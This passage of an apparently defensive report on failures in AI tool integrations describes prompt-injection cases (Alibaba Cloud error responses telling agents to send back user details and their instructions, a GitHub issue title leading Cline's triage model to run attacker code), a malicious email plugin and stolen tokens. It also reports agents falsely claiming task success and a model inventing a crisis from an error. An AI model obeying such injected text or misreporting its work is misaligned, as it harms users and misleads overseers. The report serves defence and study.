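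The competition supports using such designs, since every model failed without one, but it did not measure how well they work. These designs also make an assistant less flexible, since a customer whose problem fits none of the labels would need help from a person. The separation does not ensure that data is true either, so a false stock figure planted by an attacker could still lead to an unneeded order.

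The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports a case that shows the danger of exempting well-known services from the separation. In late 2026, a developer using Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool through an AI agent began to receive error responses containing instructions for the agent to send back the computer's login name, an email address, the agent's own instructions and a list of the tools it could use. The developer repeated the request with a separate program and found that the response came over a connection with a valid certificate for the company's own domain.

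Alibaba Cloud said the responses were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop returning them as prompts. The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other user's agent did. However, the instructions arrived as an error, and MCP clients should pass tool errors to the model. A host that does so should also treat error text as untrusted data.

### Misleading descriptions and altered plugins

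Because the model receives a tool's description before it makes any call, a plugin maker can influence a conversation even if the model never uses the plugin. The description of the carrier's parcel tool might include a false statement that the carrier must receive a customer's contact details before any refund. If the model relied on that statement, it would send the carrier contact details that the lookup did not need. The host could limit the damage by passing on only the tracking number from the model's call.

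The hijacking competition does not show how often attacks through tool descriptions would work, because participants controlled emails, files and other retrieved data, not the descriptions. An employee can read the descriptions before approving a plugin and again whenever they change, but this does not help if the code does something other than what the description says.

A package called `postmark-mcp` did this in 2025. It was an MCP server that let AI applications send email through Postmark, a service that sends emails for other companies. It appeared on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. According to Postmark, an impostor published it under the company's name and built trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then sent a hidden copy of each email to an outside server. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, citing the security firm Koi Security, reports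 about 1,500 downloads a week and says that the publisher had copied a genuine project and added a single line. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also dates the change to version 1.0.16.

The impostor obtained the text of every email that passed through the plugin, which could include password resets and invoices. This was a silent failure for the user, since a hidden copy need not affect delivery to the intended recipient. Ordinary tests of the first 15 versions would have passed because the theft had not begun. A contract test of version 1.0.16 would probably have passed too, unless it checked the full list of recipients.

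Version pinning would have kept the new code out until someone reviewed it. A simpler check, asking Postmark whether the package was its own, would have worked from the start, because the company had not published its MCP server on npm at that time.

### Credentials stolen from an integration

An attacker who steals a plugin's credentials does not need to deceive a model. The largest documented case involved Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses put Drift on their websites and connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Each connection relied on an *OAuth token*, a credential that lets one service use an account on another without the account's password.

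The theft began with Salesloft's GitHub account, which intruders accessed between March and June 2025, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. From there they reached Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data, then searched it for passwords and keys to other services. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google email accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

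Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed timeline. The attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent part of the next few days counting records and checking how much data the system would release. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the job to hide the export. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August. It found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, where customers had pasted them while asking for help, and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

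Testing Drift's chat model could not have revealed this weakness, because the attacker did not need the model. The same pattern appeared in April 2026 at Vercel, a company that hosts websites (Vercel, 2026). An attacker compromised Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee used, and took over the employee's Google account. The attacker then used that account to get into Vercel's systems and read some customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and keys.

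Data can also leak through an integration without an attacker. The project-management company Asana released an MCP server on 1 May 2025, and UpGuard (2025) reports that a bug in it could show one organisation's data to users from another. Asana found the bug on 4 June and took the server offline. It estimated that the bug had affected about 1,000 customers, according to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025). Asana said the incident did not result from a hack, and there was no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

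| | Asana | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A programming error | Theft of credentials |
| Who received the data | Possibly other users, by chance | Someone who searched it for more credentials |
| Effort to hide it | None | The attacker deleted export jobs |
| What ended it | A correction to the code | Cancellation of the tokens, though the stolen data could still contain working passwords |

Asana could have found its bug by logging in as one customer and requesting another's records. Such a test works because a programming error behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing for it. After the Drift theft, each victim also had to search the stolen text for credentials and replace them before the attacker could use them.

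### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving each component only the access that its task requires. The parcel carrier's server needs only tracking numbers, so its credential should not give access to the shop's customer records. The assistant's refund tool can be restricted to orders from the customer in the current conversation and to a maximum amount. Hostile text in a delivery note could then do less harm, even if the model followed it.

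The Drift case offers some evidence that such limits work. Larsen and colleagues report that the stolen email tokens could open only those accounts in an organisation that users had connected to Drift. The identity-security company Okta also used Drift, and someone tried to use a stolen token to enter its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* says that the attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. This control limits where a credential works, whereas least privilege limits what it can do, but the two serve the same purpose. Okta sells products for managing access, so it has a commercial interest in promoting such controls. Even so, the comparison with Cloudflare is informative, because the same campaign targeted both companies and only Cloudflare lost data. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*, Okta escaped again when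 attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another sales application, in late October 2025.

Cloudflare now recommends both kinds of limit, along with frequent replacement of credentials. But a component may need access to sensitive data to do its job. A support tool that can read support cases can also read any password a customer has pasted into one. An agent with permission to refund €20 can still send the money to the wrong person.

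Permissions can also be wider than they look. Cline, the maker of a coding agent, describes an example in its *Post-mortem* (2026). In December 2025, it added an automated job in which a Claude model sorted the bug reports on its GitHub page. Anyone could post a report, and the model could run commands on the machine that processed it, so hostile text in a report's title could lead the model to run an attacker's code. Cline had restricted the job's permissions so that it could read the company's source code but not change it. However, the job shared a store of temporary files with another job that published new releases. An attacker could plant altered files there, wait for the publishing job to load them, and so obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

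Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline did not act on the report until Khan made it public on 9 February. It then removed the job within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not requested. The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), quoting another blog, reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline found no malicious code in the package and no theft of user data. Its account explains how an attacker could have obtained the token but does not trace the actual theft.

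Cline has since removed the AI job and stopped its publishing jobs from using the shared store. When it replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works.

### Package signing

*Package signing* lets a computer check who published a piece of software and whether anyone has altered it since. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature from the package's contents, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one character of the package, the check fails.

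A signature does not show how the publisher made the package, so Cline now publishes each version with a signed *provenance* record that links it to a particular state of the source code and a particular run of the publishing job. It has also abolished long-lived npm tokens. With both measures in place, the intruder of 17 February would have had no lasting token to use, and a package made elsewhere would have lacked a valid record. Cline adopted the measures after the incident, so the case does not show how well they would withstand a new attack. They also protect only users whose software checks the record and refuses a package without one.

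Provenance would give less protection against an attacker who controlled the publishing job. The flaw that Khan reported could have given an attacker that control, and an altered package from that job might still have carried a genuine provenance record. Cline's separation of the publishing job from the shared store is therefore as important as the signature.

A dishonest publisher can sign its own software. The impostor behind `postmark-mcp` could have signed all 16 versions, and the signatures would have correctly shown that the same person published them. A signature would have helped only someone who knew which key belonged to the real Postmark. If a plugin runs on another company's servers, the shop has no package to check. A certificate can confirm which company's server the host has reached, but the text from that server may still be unsafe to follow, as the Alibaba Cloud responses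 showed.

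## Why tests, monitoring and investigations miss the cause

After a tool integration fails, someone has to notice the problem, find the component where it began, and establish who was responsible. Each task needs different evidence. With the 260 unneeded mugs, a warehouse worker might notice the pile of boxes within days. Finding the cause means tracing the order back to a stock tool that counted zero stock for a warehouse it couldn't reach. Responsibility could lie with the engineer who wrote that rule, the team whose warehouse service timed out, or the manager who let an agent place orders without a check.

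### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how failures escape notice. It covers a single personal assistant, which Wu built and runs on one Mac. The assistant connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord through OpenClaw, the agent program that also featured in the Cline incident, and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as nightly digests of stored notes. By June 2026 it had 4,286 *unit tests*, which each check a small piece of code in isolation, and 827 governance checks, which test every day whether the code and the running system still obey written rules.

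Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automated indicator looked normal. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanisms recurred in unrelated programs.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks: the code is right, but the computer behaves unexpectedly | 1, plus smaller events | A text-processing program on the Mac stopped at an invalid character and disabled the monitoring script for seven days |
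| Wrong assumptions: the code expects a layout or format that the live system does not have | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and then ran without its filter for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors: a layer discards the error or its cause | 5 | A digest failed for two days with the message "502: Bad Gateway", although the real cause was an exhausted free quota at a backup model provider |
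| Fabrication: a model turns an error into a plausible story | 4 | A digest reported a crisis at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, that had never happened |
| Omissions and blind spots: a person skips a step, or a diagnostic tool fails unnoticed | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The invented crisis began with a malformed character in one of about 290 notes. The character cut a request short, and the system's model service returned an error. A logging function wrote that error to the channel that carried the job's data, so the next model received the error text in place of notes. That model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it out as a routine digest. The most important repair was a single redirection symbol that moved diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

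The 60-day silence involved backups to an external disk. macOS had blocked both the backup program and the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the cause in the operating system's log. The tools now record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

### Why the checks stayed green

People caught roughly 70% of the silent failures by checking the system's output, for example when a digest looked shallow or did not arrive. Unit tests caught almost none, but this follows from Wu's choice of cases, since an error that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. The 70% figure may also be high because the owner was unusually attentive. Even so, thousands of tests passed while the system had failures that a reader could see.

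Wu also concluded that the governance checks would have fully prevented none of the first 15 incidents and given partial warning of two. This is partly because any incident that the checks had prevented would not be in the sample. In 12 of the 15 cases, the checks missed the problem because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. The checks that Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases (87%).

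Wu divides most causes into a *trigger*, an *amplifier* that spreads the error and a *concealer* that hides it. In the mug order, the trigger was the timeout, the amplifier was the rule that counted a missing warehouse as zero, and the concealer was a log that nobody read. Restarting the warehouse service would remove only the trigger, so the next timeout could produce another unneeded order. Every recurrence in Wu's records followed a repair that fixed only the trigger.

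Wu's main remedy is to turn each lesson into a general rule, and then into a program that scans all the code for violations. Wu once fixed a missing line in one program but did nothing more, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. No failure covered by a scanner had recurred by the end of the study, though some scanners were only weeks old. Wu also spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, and sends alarms through a channel that still works when the monitored system is down. Another program compares the jobs that should run with those actually on the schedule. Because of a bug, that program created duplicate schedule entries three times, so audits may now observe the system but not change it.

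The percentages come from one system over eight weeks and do not transfer to the shop. Wu classified the incidents together with Claude, the AI model that had helped build the system, write the incident reports and draft the paper, and nobody checked their labels independently. Failures that were still silent in June are missing, so the longest silent failure may have lasted more than 60 days. But the mechanisms do not depend on Wu's software, because any host can discard the cause of an error or pass an error message to a model as data.

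### Success codes and success stories

Monitoring software that counts status codes misses silent failures, because a success code shows only that a server handled the request. The software would count both the stock tool's reply of 40 mugs and a truncated list as successes. Even the monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built often missed truncated lists.

A host can test the content instead, as Dip and colleagues propose. If a search filter works, changing its value should normally change the result. If a tool reports that it has saved a delivery address, reading the record back should return the new address. Each test requires an extra call, and some services don't show changes immediately, which can cause false alarms.

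An agent's own report of success is also weak evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the state of simulated environments after 9,876 runs of the tau2-bench benchmark and 1,879 runs of another. On tau2-bench tasks where only the agent could change the records, 45% to 48% of failures included a false claim of success. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could act as well.

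Second models were poor at spotting the false claims. Advani tested five on tau2-bench, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to treat confident closing phrases as evidence that the claims were true. A simple detector based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on.

Monitors that detect failed agent runs may partly learn patterns specific to a benchmark. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that much of these monitors' reported success comes from simple regularities, such as failed runs being longer. They also warn that most alarms will be false when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs fail, and a monitor flags 80% of the failed runs and 10% of the good ones. That makes 80 real alarms and 990 false ones, so only about one alarm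 in 13 is real. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using a monitor to decide which runs people review first.

### Testing the alarms

A check that always passes may itself be broken. Wu found 67 governance checks that had passed for months without testing anything. The program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field, found nothing and ran an empty instruction. Wu discovered this when he deliberately broke a rule and a new check did not react. Wu now tests every new check by breaking the rule it covers, confirming that it reacts, and then undoing the change.

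This fault injection tests the alarms as well as the agent. In a broader exercise, Wu staged 16 breakdowns, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected blind spots. The system caught all 16 only after Wu added checks for gaps the exercise exposed.

The shop could run similar tests every month and after every update, on a copy of its system with a dummy supplier. An engineer would disconnect the main warehouse and check whether the mug order stops and the right employee receives an alert. Other tests could return half of a customer's orders with a success code, replace a valid token with an expired one, or delay a payment confirmation until after the timeout. Before each test, the engineer should write down the expected result, including who gets the alert, how soon, and whether it identifies the cause. The test should count as failed if the alert reads only "502: Bad Gateway".

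These tests take staff time, and a copy may behave differently from the live system, as with Wu's environment quirks. They also cover only faults someone has thought of, so they cannot replace reading real output.

### One symptom, several sources

Even when the shop knows that an order lookup has failed, the error message may not show which side of the boundary to repair. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) presents a taxonomy that separates the source of a failure from the place where it appears. The table applies the taxonomy's three kinds of source to the lookup.

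| Source | What happened | Where to look for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The model made up an order number | The model's instructions and the checks on its calls |
| Outside the agent | The call was valid, but the order service was down | The service, its credentials or a fallback |
| Both | The service returned a garbled record, and the assistant used it unchecked | The service and the missing check |

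Li and colleagues collected 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where they searched bug reports, proposed code changes and the discussions around them. The GitHub records cover 229 projects, and each describes a single failure. The researchers labeled every record with its source, one of 65 specific failure types, the stage of work at which the failure arose, and the ability involved, such as reasoning or carrying out actions.

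Of the GitHub failures, 51.7% came from the agent, 47.5% from outside it and 0.8% from both. The largest group was the 771 failures that arose while an agent was carrying out an action, such as calling a tool or running code. Within this group, 61% came from outside the agent and 39% from the agent, so blaming the model for every failed action in this sample would be wrong in most cases.

The source of a failure also seems to affect where developers fix it. In a sample of 50 failures from that group, 17 had a visible fix. Ten of those 17 came from outside the agent, and developers fixed all ten outside it. The other seven came from the agent, and developers fixed four of them in the agent and three through configuration, framework or documentation changes. Seventeen cases are too few to show that sorting failures by source leads to better repairs.

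The shares depend heavily on where researchers look. Failures of outside services and tools made up 26.3% of the GitHub records but only 2.8% of those from papers, which dealt more with planning, reasoning and perception. In the MCP bug reports that Taraghi and colleagues studied, the language model was rarely the cause. These figures don't measure how often each source causes failures in practice, because developers report some problems far more readily than others.

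Two people independently labelled the source of 150 GitHub failures, with an agreement score of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues' taxonomy also fitted 68 of 69 failures from later papers. They assign a failure to the stage where the fault entered if the evidence reveals it, and otherwise to the stage where the first sign appeared. This rule reflects the general difficulty that thin records can show where a failure first appeared without showing its cause.

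### Finding the step where a failure began

A long run may contain several errors, some of them harmless. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, examined 310 runs in which agents diagnosed faults in computer systems. They labelled each run using MAST, a list of 14 kinds of agent failure. In the table, recall is the share of the correct causes that the agent found.

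| Model | Runs | Average recall | Kinds of failure per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, which can be useful when an engineer is waiting for a service to recover. Incorrect verification, in which an agent checks its work badly or declares success without real evidence, was a stronger sign of failure. It was 52% more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure, yet they also list it among the flaws from which a run can recover. The counts show which flaws accompany failure but don't identify its cause. The researchers recommend requiring outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before an agent may finish.

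An investigator can identify a cause by changing one step and seeing whether the outcome changes. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the *decisive error* as the earliest action whose correction would have turned failure into success. To find it, a model given the right answer corrects the first step of a failed run, and the system continues from there. If the run still fails, the model tries the second step, and so on until a run succeeds. The researchers also corrupted one step of a successful run, and if that run then failed, they knew the cause. They used more than 2,000 runs labelled in these two ways to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B, to find decisive errors from the record alone.

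In one example, several agents incorrectly identified the region with the highest sales of infant formula. An untrained model of the same size attributed the failure to a program error at step 6. AgenTracer-8B identified step 2, where an agent had fetched a file with the wrong date. Evidence of this mistake appeared only at step 11.

But AgenTracer-8B often missed the cause when tested on Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs introduced by *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It named the responsible agent in 64% to 70% of cases but found the exact step much less often. The table shows these results and three newer ones.

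| Method | Failures tested | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer-8B | Who&When, hand-built systems | 21% |
| AgenTracer-8B | Who&When, automatically built systems | 37–43% |
| RCTA | LongRCA, natural failures in long runs | 24% |
| RecordRoute | TraceElephant, natural failures | 27% |
| RecordRoute | Who&When Pro, injected failures | 91% |

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures in which the run continued for a median of 48 steps after the original error. The paper's method, RCTA, first gathers suspicious steps and then checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. Stronger models raised RCTA's score to only about 30% on a sample of 200 runs.

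In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to compare the wording of the steps in a run and pick the most suspicious one. The program found 91% of errors that researchers had planted but only 27% of those that arose naturally in TraceElephant.

One likely reason is that planted errors leave clues to their location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that in one part of Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore found the error 99.7% of the time, without any understanding of the task. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when reasoning was added after the error. The study did not test RecordRoute, but RecordRoute also relies on wording, so the shop should judge a diagnostic tool by its results on natural failures.

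Poor methods do not explain every low score on natural failures, because many runs evidently have no obvious starting point for the failure. When two people independently labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same role in 66.1% of comparisons and the same step in 40.3%. Their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of comparisons, though experts later settled the disagreements.

### What a trace must record

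A *trace* is a record of the steps in a run, and its contents limit what an investigator can find. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant from 220 failures, recording each agent's instructions, inputs, outputs and tool calls. Their method found the exact step that caused the failure in 30% of cases with full traces, compared with 17% when it had only the agents' outputs. Rerunning parts of the failed task raised the average to 33%.

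For the mug order, a useful trace entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "call": "stock-17",
  "used_by": ["plan-3", "order-8"],
  "tool": "get_stock",
  "tool_version": "2.3.1",
  "schema_version": "5",
  "arguments": { "item": "mug-blue" },
  "attempts": 1,
  "status": "success",
  "raw_result": { "item": "mug-blue", "in_stock": 40 },
  "warehouses_expected": 2,
  "warehouses_replied": 1,
  "side_effects": []
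}
```

The call has a success status, even though only one of two warehouses replied. The tool and schema versions would show whether either had changed since the last test. The arguments show whether the tool was sent the wrong query or returned the wrong answer to a correct one. The raw result, saved before the host or model shortens it, shows that the figure of 40 came from the tool, not the model.

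If the host retried the call, the entry should also give the time and outcome of each attempt. An entry for a payment should include the idempotency key. The purchase entry should list the order as a side effect and include the supplier's order number, because a record of the agent's request does not prove that an order exists. The `used_by` field links the stock figure to the plan and the order that relied on it. The two warehouse counts still have to come from the stock tool.

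Zhu and Pu (2026) tested which parts of a trace reveal a cause in *TelemetrySuffBench*. In 216 simulated runs, they made one component select a valid reference to the wrong record. Later components followed the reference correctly, and the error became visible only near the end. Zhu and Pu then mixed in 96 runs without the error and asked five models to find where it began.

With the full trace, the models found the exact step where the failure began in 34% to 97% of faulty runs. Zhu and Pu also tested traces that kept the status codes, tool names, arguments and links between steps but left out the tool results and the record of the original choice. The models still detected nearly every failure, but they found the origin in at most 0.5% of cases and usually selected the step where the damage appeared. Removing only the record of the original choice reduced every model's score for finding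 the origin to zero.

### The cost of fuller traces

Full traces create a privacy problem because they copy whatever passes through the tools, including customers' addresses and complaints. They can also contain credentials, as Cloudflare's stolen support cases did. But hiding all content removes the evidence. The same five models had found between 10% and 24% of the decisive steps in the TraceElephant runs, but they found none when Zhu and Pu replaced the content with a redaction mark.

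Selective redaction may be a better compromise. In the simulated runs, four of the five models did at least as well after Zhu and Pu removed the tools' inputs and results but kept the agents' choices and the sources behind them. That worked because the fault was in an agent's choice. To diagnose a truncated result, an investigator would need the result itself or at least a count of its rows. The shop could replace each customer's name with a consistent code, which would still show whether two steps concerned the same person. It could also remove credentials before storage, let only a few employees read the traces, and delete them after a fixed period. However, if it deletes traces after 30 days, the evidence for a failure that goes unnoticed for 60 may be gone.

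The storage a trace needs depends on how the host saves the model's input. If a run has 150 steps and each adds 20 kilobytes of text, saving each piece once takes 3 megabytes. Saving the whole input again at every step takes about 227 megabytes, because each copy contains everything before it. The host can store each piece once and refer to it by its identifier. It could also keep full traces for all runs with side effects and only a sample of the rest, but then it might have no trace when a simple lookup goes wrong.

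### Who was responsible

Even when the decisive step is known, researchers assign responsibility by different rules. The LongRCA annotators looked for the earliest serious error that nobody repaired, which in the mug order appears to be the stock count. Chen and colleagues hold a checking component responsible if it was supposed to catch the error and did not. By that rule, the purchasing agent would be responsible if it was supposed to verify stock figures.

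Both rules choose among the components in the trace, so they cannot show whether an engineer ignored a warning about missing warehouses, whether a plugin maker had promised complete data, or who decided that orders under €1,000 needed no approval. Investigators need contracts, design documents and approval records to answer those questions. The 2024 Generative AI Profile from NIST, the US standards institute, also warns that problems can be hard to attribute when a system has many outside components.

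A model may name a cause even when the evidence cannot single one out. Zhu and Pu created pairs of runs that had different origins but looked identical in the trace, and told the models to answer "insufficient evidence" in such cases. Every model avoided naming an origin when the trace contained little information. When the trace contained more detail but still not enough to identify the origin, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%.

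Telling the models to rule out the alternatives first reduced the rate to 38.9% for GPT-5.5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Opus 5, but did not change it for the other two. The instruction also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline more often when the evidence was sufficient. A person should check whether the trace rules out the other candidates before the shop blames a supplier or an employee based on such a diagnosis.

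## What NIST's Generative AI Profile says about plugins and third-party components

The main US government guidance on deciding which generative AI risks to deal with first is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (July 2024). It is usually called the Profile. It accompanies the general framework that NIST released in January 2023 as a guide to the risks of all kinds of AI. A *profile* applies that framework to one setting or technology, in this case generative AI.

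Both documents are voluntary. The shop may adopt all of the Profile's suggested actions, some of them or none.

The 2024 text still appears to be current in December 2026. NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, listed it in mid-2026 without announcing a replacement. According to the page, the 2023 framework "is being revised", so the Profile may eventually have to change too. The only new profile mentioned there was one on critical infrastructure, for which a plan was released in April 2026.

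### Risk and the four functions

NIST defines risk as a composite measure of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, but gives no formula for combining the two. Under this definition, a tool has no fixed level of risk, because the consequences depend on how it is used. The stock tool that ignores a missing warehouse poses a small risk if an employee only glances at its figures, but a larger one if an agent uses them to order mugs.

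The framework divides the work into four functions.

| Function | Purpose | Example for the shop's stock agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, responsibilities and limits on acceptable risk | Decide who may connect a new tool and who may switch the agent off |
| Map | Establish how people will use the system, what it depends on and whom it could harm | Record that the stock figure comes from two warehouses and that the purchasing agent relies on it |
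| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | Disconnect one warehouse in a test and count the wrong orders |
| Manage | Respond to the most important risks, monitor the system and recover from incidents | Block orders based on incomplete counts |

The Profile contains 212 suggested actions under these functions. Each has a code, such as GV-6.2-001 for the first action under the heading Govern 6.2. Each is also tagged with one or more of twelve risks, which range from help with chemical weapons to environmental damage. The twelfth risk, Value Chain and Component Integration, is the closest match for a failed plugin.

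### What section 2.12 covers

A *value chain* is the series of suppliers whose data, models and software go into a product. In section 2.12, NIST gives purchased datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries as examples of third-party components. A supplier may have obtained these components improperly, or nobody may have vetted them, which leaves the companies using them with less transparency and accountability.

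This problem also affects older software, but NIST gives three reasons why generative AI makes it worse. The training data may be too large for people to check. Training a large model is so difficult that many products reuse the same few models. And companies may build generative AI into many other devices and services. With so many outside parts, it may be difficult to tell which one caused a problem. Automated diagnosis has since scored low on natural failures, which supports this.

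The final text also warns that errors in third-party components can make a system less accurate and less robust. The corresponding section of the April 2024 public draft, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), did not include this general statement about accuracy. NIST gives the example of wrong labels in the datasets that developers use to compare models. Such labels could lead the shop to choose a worse model, but that is a very different problem from a server that drops half of a customer's orders.

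Most of the examples in section 2.12 are things a company can examine before using them. A plugin that runs on another company's server is harder to vet because its code, data or defaults may change after the examination. The section's wording covers such a plugin as a third-party component but gives no guidance on this difference.

Faults in a company's own tools fit NIST's definition of this risk less well, because it mainly covers "upstream third-party components" and poor vetting of suppliers. The shop's own engineers wrote the stock tool that counted a missing warehouse as zero, and the shop runs the warehouse service that timed out. The definition also includes other issues that reduce transparency or accountability, which could cover the stock tool's hidden timeout. But an employee looking for supplier problems would probably not record the timeout under this risk.

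The category's breadth also limits its usefulness. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, argued in its comments on the draft that eleven of the twelve risks already fitted within the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and reliability. It placed component integration under "secure and resilient", but in the final Profile this is the only risk that NIST links to all seven characteristics. An incident reported only as "component integration" could therefore mean that customers received false information, lost privacy or waited for a server that was down.

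### The two places that mention plugins

The profile names plugins in only two places. One is Action GV-4.2-003, which suggests that companies check whether their impact documents cover downstream effects "such as the use of third-party plugins". For the shop, this means writing down what could happen if the parcel carrier's plugin returned an old delivery status or exposed customers' addresses, and who would be harmed.

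The other mention is in an appendix on incident disclosure, where NIST calls documenting and reviewing plugins especially important because the content that passes through them is often spread across systems with inconsistent or insufficient access control. The Drift thefts and the Asana bug showed a year later that this warning was sound.

A few other passages are relevant to plugins but don't use the word. An action on supplier checks includes "tools and APIs" (an API is an interface through which one program calls another), a list of security concerns includes autonomous agents, and the section on information security describes indirect prompt injection. But the Profile doesn't explain how a tool call works or contain the words "timeout" and "retry". It came out three months after the last ChatGPT plugin conversations ended and four months before Anthropic introduced MCP, so there was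 less experience of live tool connections to draw on than there is now.

### Finding dependencies and checking suppliers

Action GV-1.3-001 lists factors for sorting AI systems into levels of risk, including dependencies between generative AI and other computer or data systems, unreliable decisions, new security weaknesses and the possibility of malicious use. By these factors, the purchasing agent should rank as riskier than a chatbot that only describes mugs, because it relies on the stock service and can spend money.

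NIST's draft also listed how often vendors release updates, but the final version leaves it out. This is unfortunate for tool integrations, because new releases often break old calls, as Ameur and colleagues found. The shop can still use release frequency as a factor, since NIST does not present the list as complete.

In MP-2.2-001, NIST suggests recording which upstream data sources an individual system relies on and whether other systems rely on that system. A record for the stock agent would name both warehouses, the stock tool and the forecasting tool, along with the purchasing agent, which acts on the result. The record would show that the forecast and the stock figure share a source, so an employee would know not to treat one as confirmation of the other. The action does not cover what happens when a source is missing, so the shop would have to add that itself.

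GV-6.1-009 is the most detailed action on suppliers. It covers checks before and after a purchase, including continuous monitoring, alerts and reviews of suppliers against databases of known incidents and vulnerabilities. GV-6.1-007 adds an inventory of every outside party with access to the company's content, and a list of approved providers. A vulnerability database could not have helped against `postmark-mcp`, the impostor's email plugin, until someone discovered and reported the theft. An approved list could have helped from the plugin's first version, but only if the person who compiled it had checked with Postmark.

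### Fallbacks and incidents

Seven actions under Govern 6.2 deal with what happens when a third party fails.

| Action | What NIST suggests | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| GV-6.2-001 | Document value-chain risks to find over-reliance on third-party data and identify fallbacks | Note that only the carrier knows where a parcel is, and that staff can telephone if its server is down |
| GV-6.2-002 | Document incidents involving third-party data and systems | Log each day on which the carrier's statuses were out of date |
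| GV-6.2-003 | Write incident plans, name who is in charge, and rehearse and improve the plans | Name the employee who disables the refund tool and have them practise it |
| GV-6.2-004 | Set policies for continuous monitoring of third-party systems | Ask the carrier's server about a dummy parcel every hour |
| GV-6.2-005 | Plan for redundant data, including copies of model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) | Keep the nightly stock count on a separate system |
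| GV-6.2-006 | Test the risks of fallbacks, which may include manual work | Switch to the nightly count for an hour and see whether orders show its age |
| GV-6.2-007 | Review contracts for liability, notice of serious incidents and response times | Require the carrier to report a data leak within a day |

None of the practical decisions in the last column comes from the Profile. GV-6.2-004, for instance, suggests a policy for continuous monitoring, but the shop could comply by watching only status codes, which would miss every silent failure.

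GV-6.2-006 is valuable because a fallback can introduce its own faults. For example, a system that switches payment providers during a timeout may make the same payment twice. Testing the fallback could reveal this before the system handles real money.

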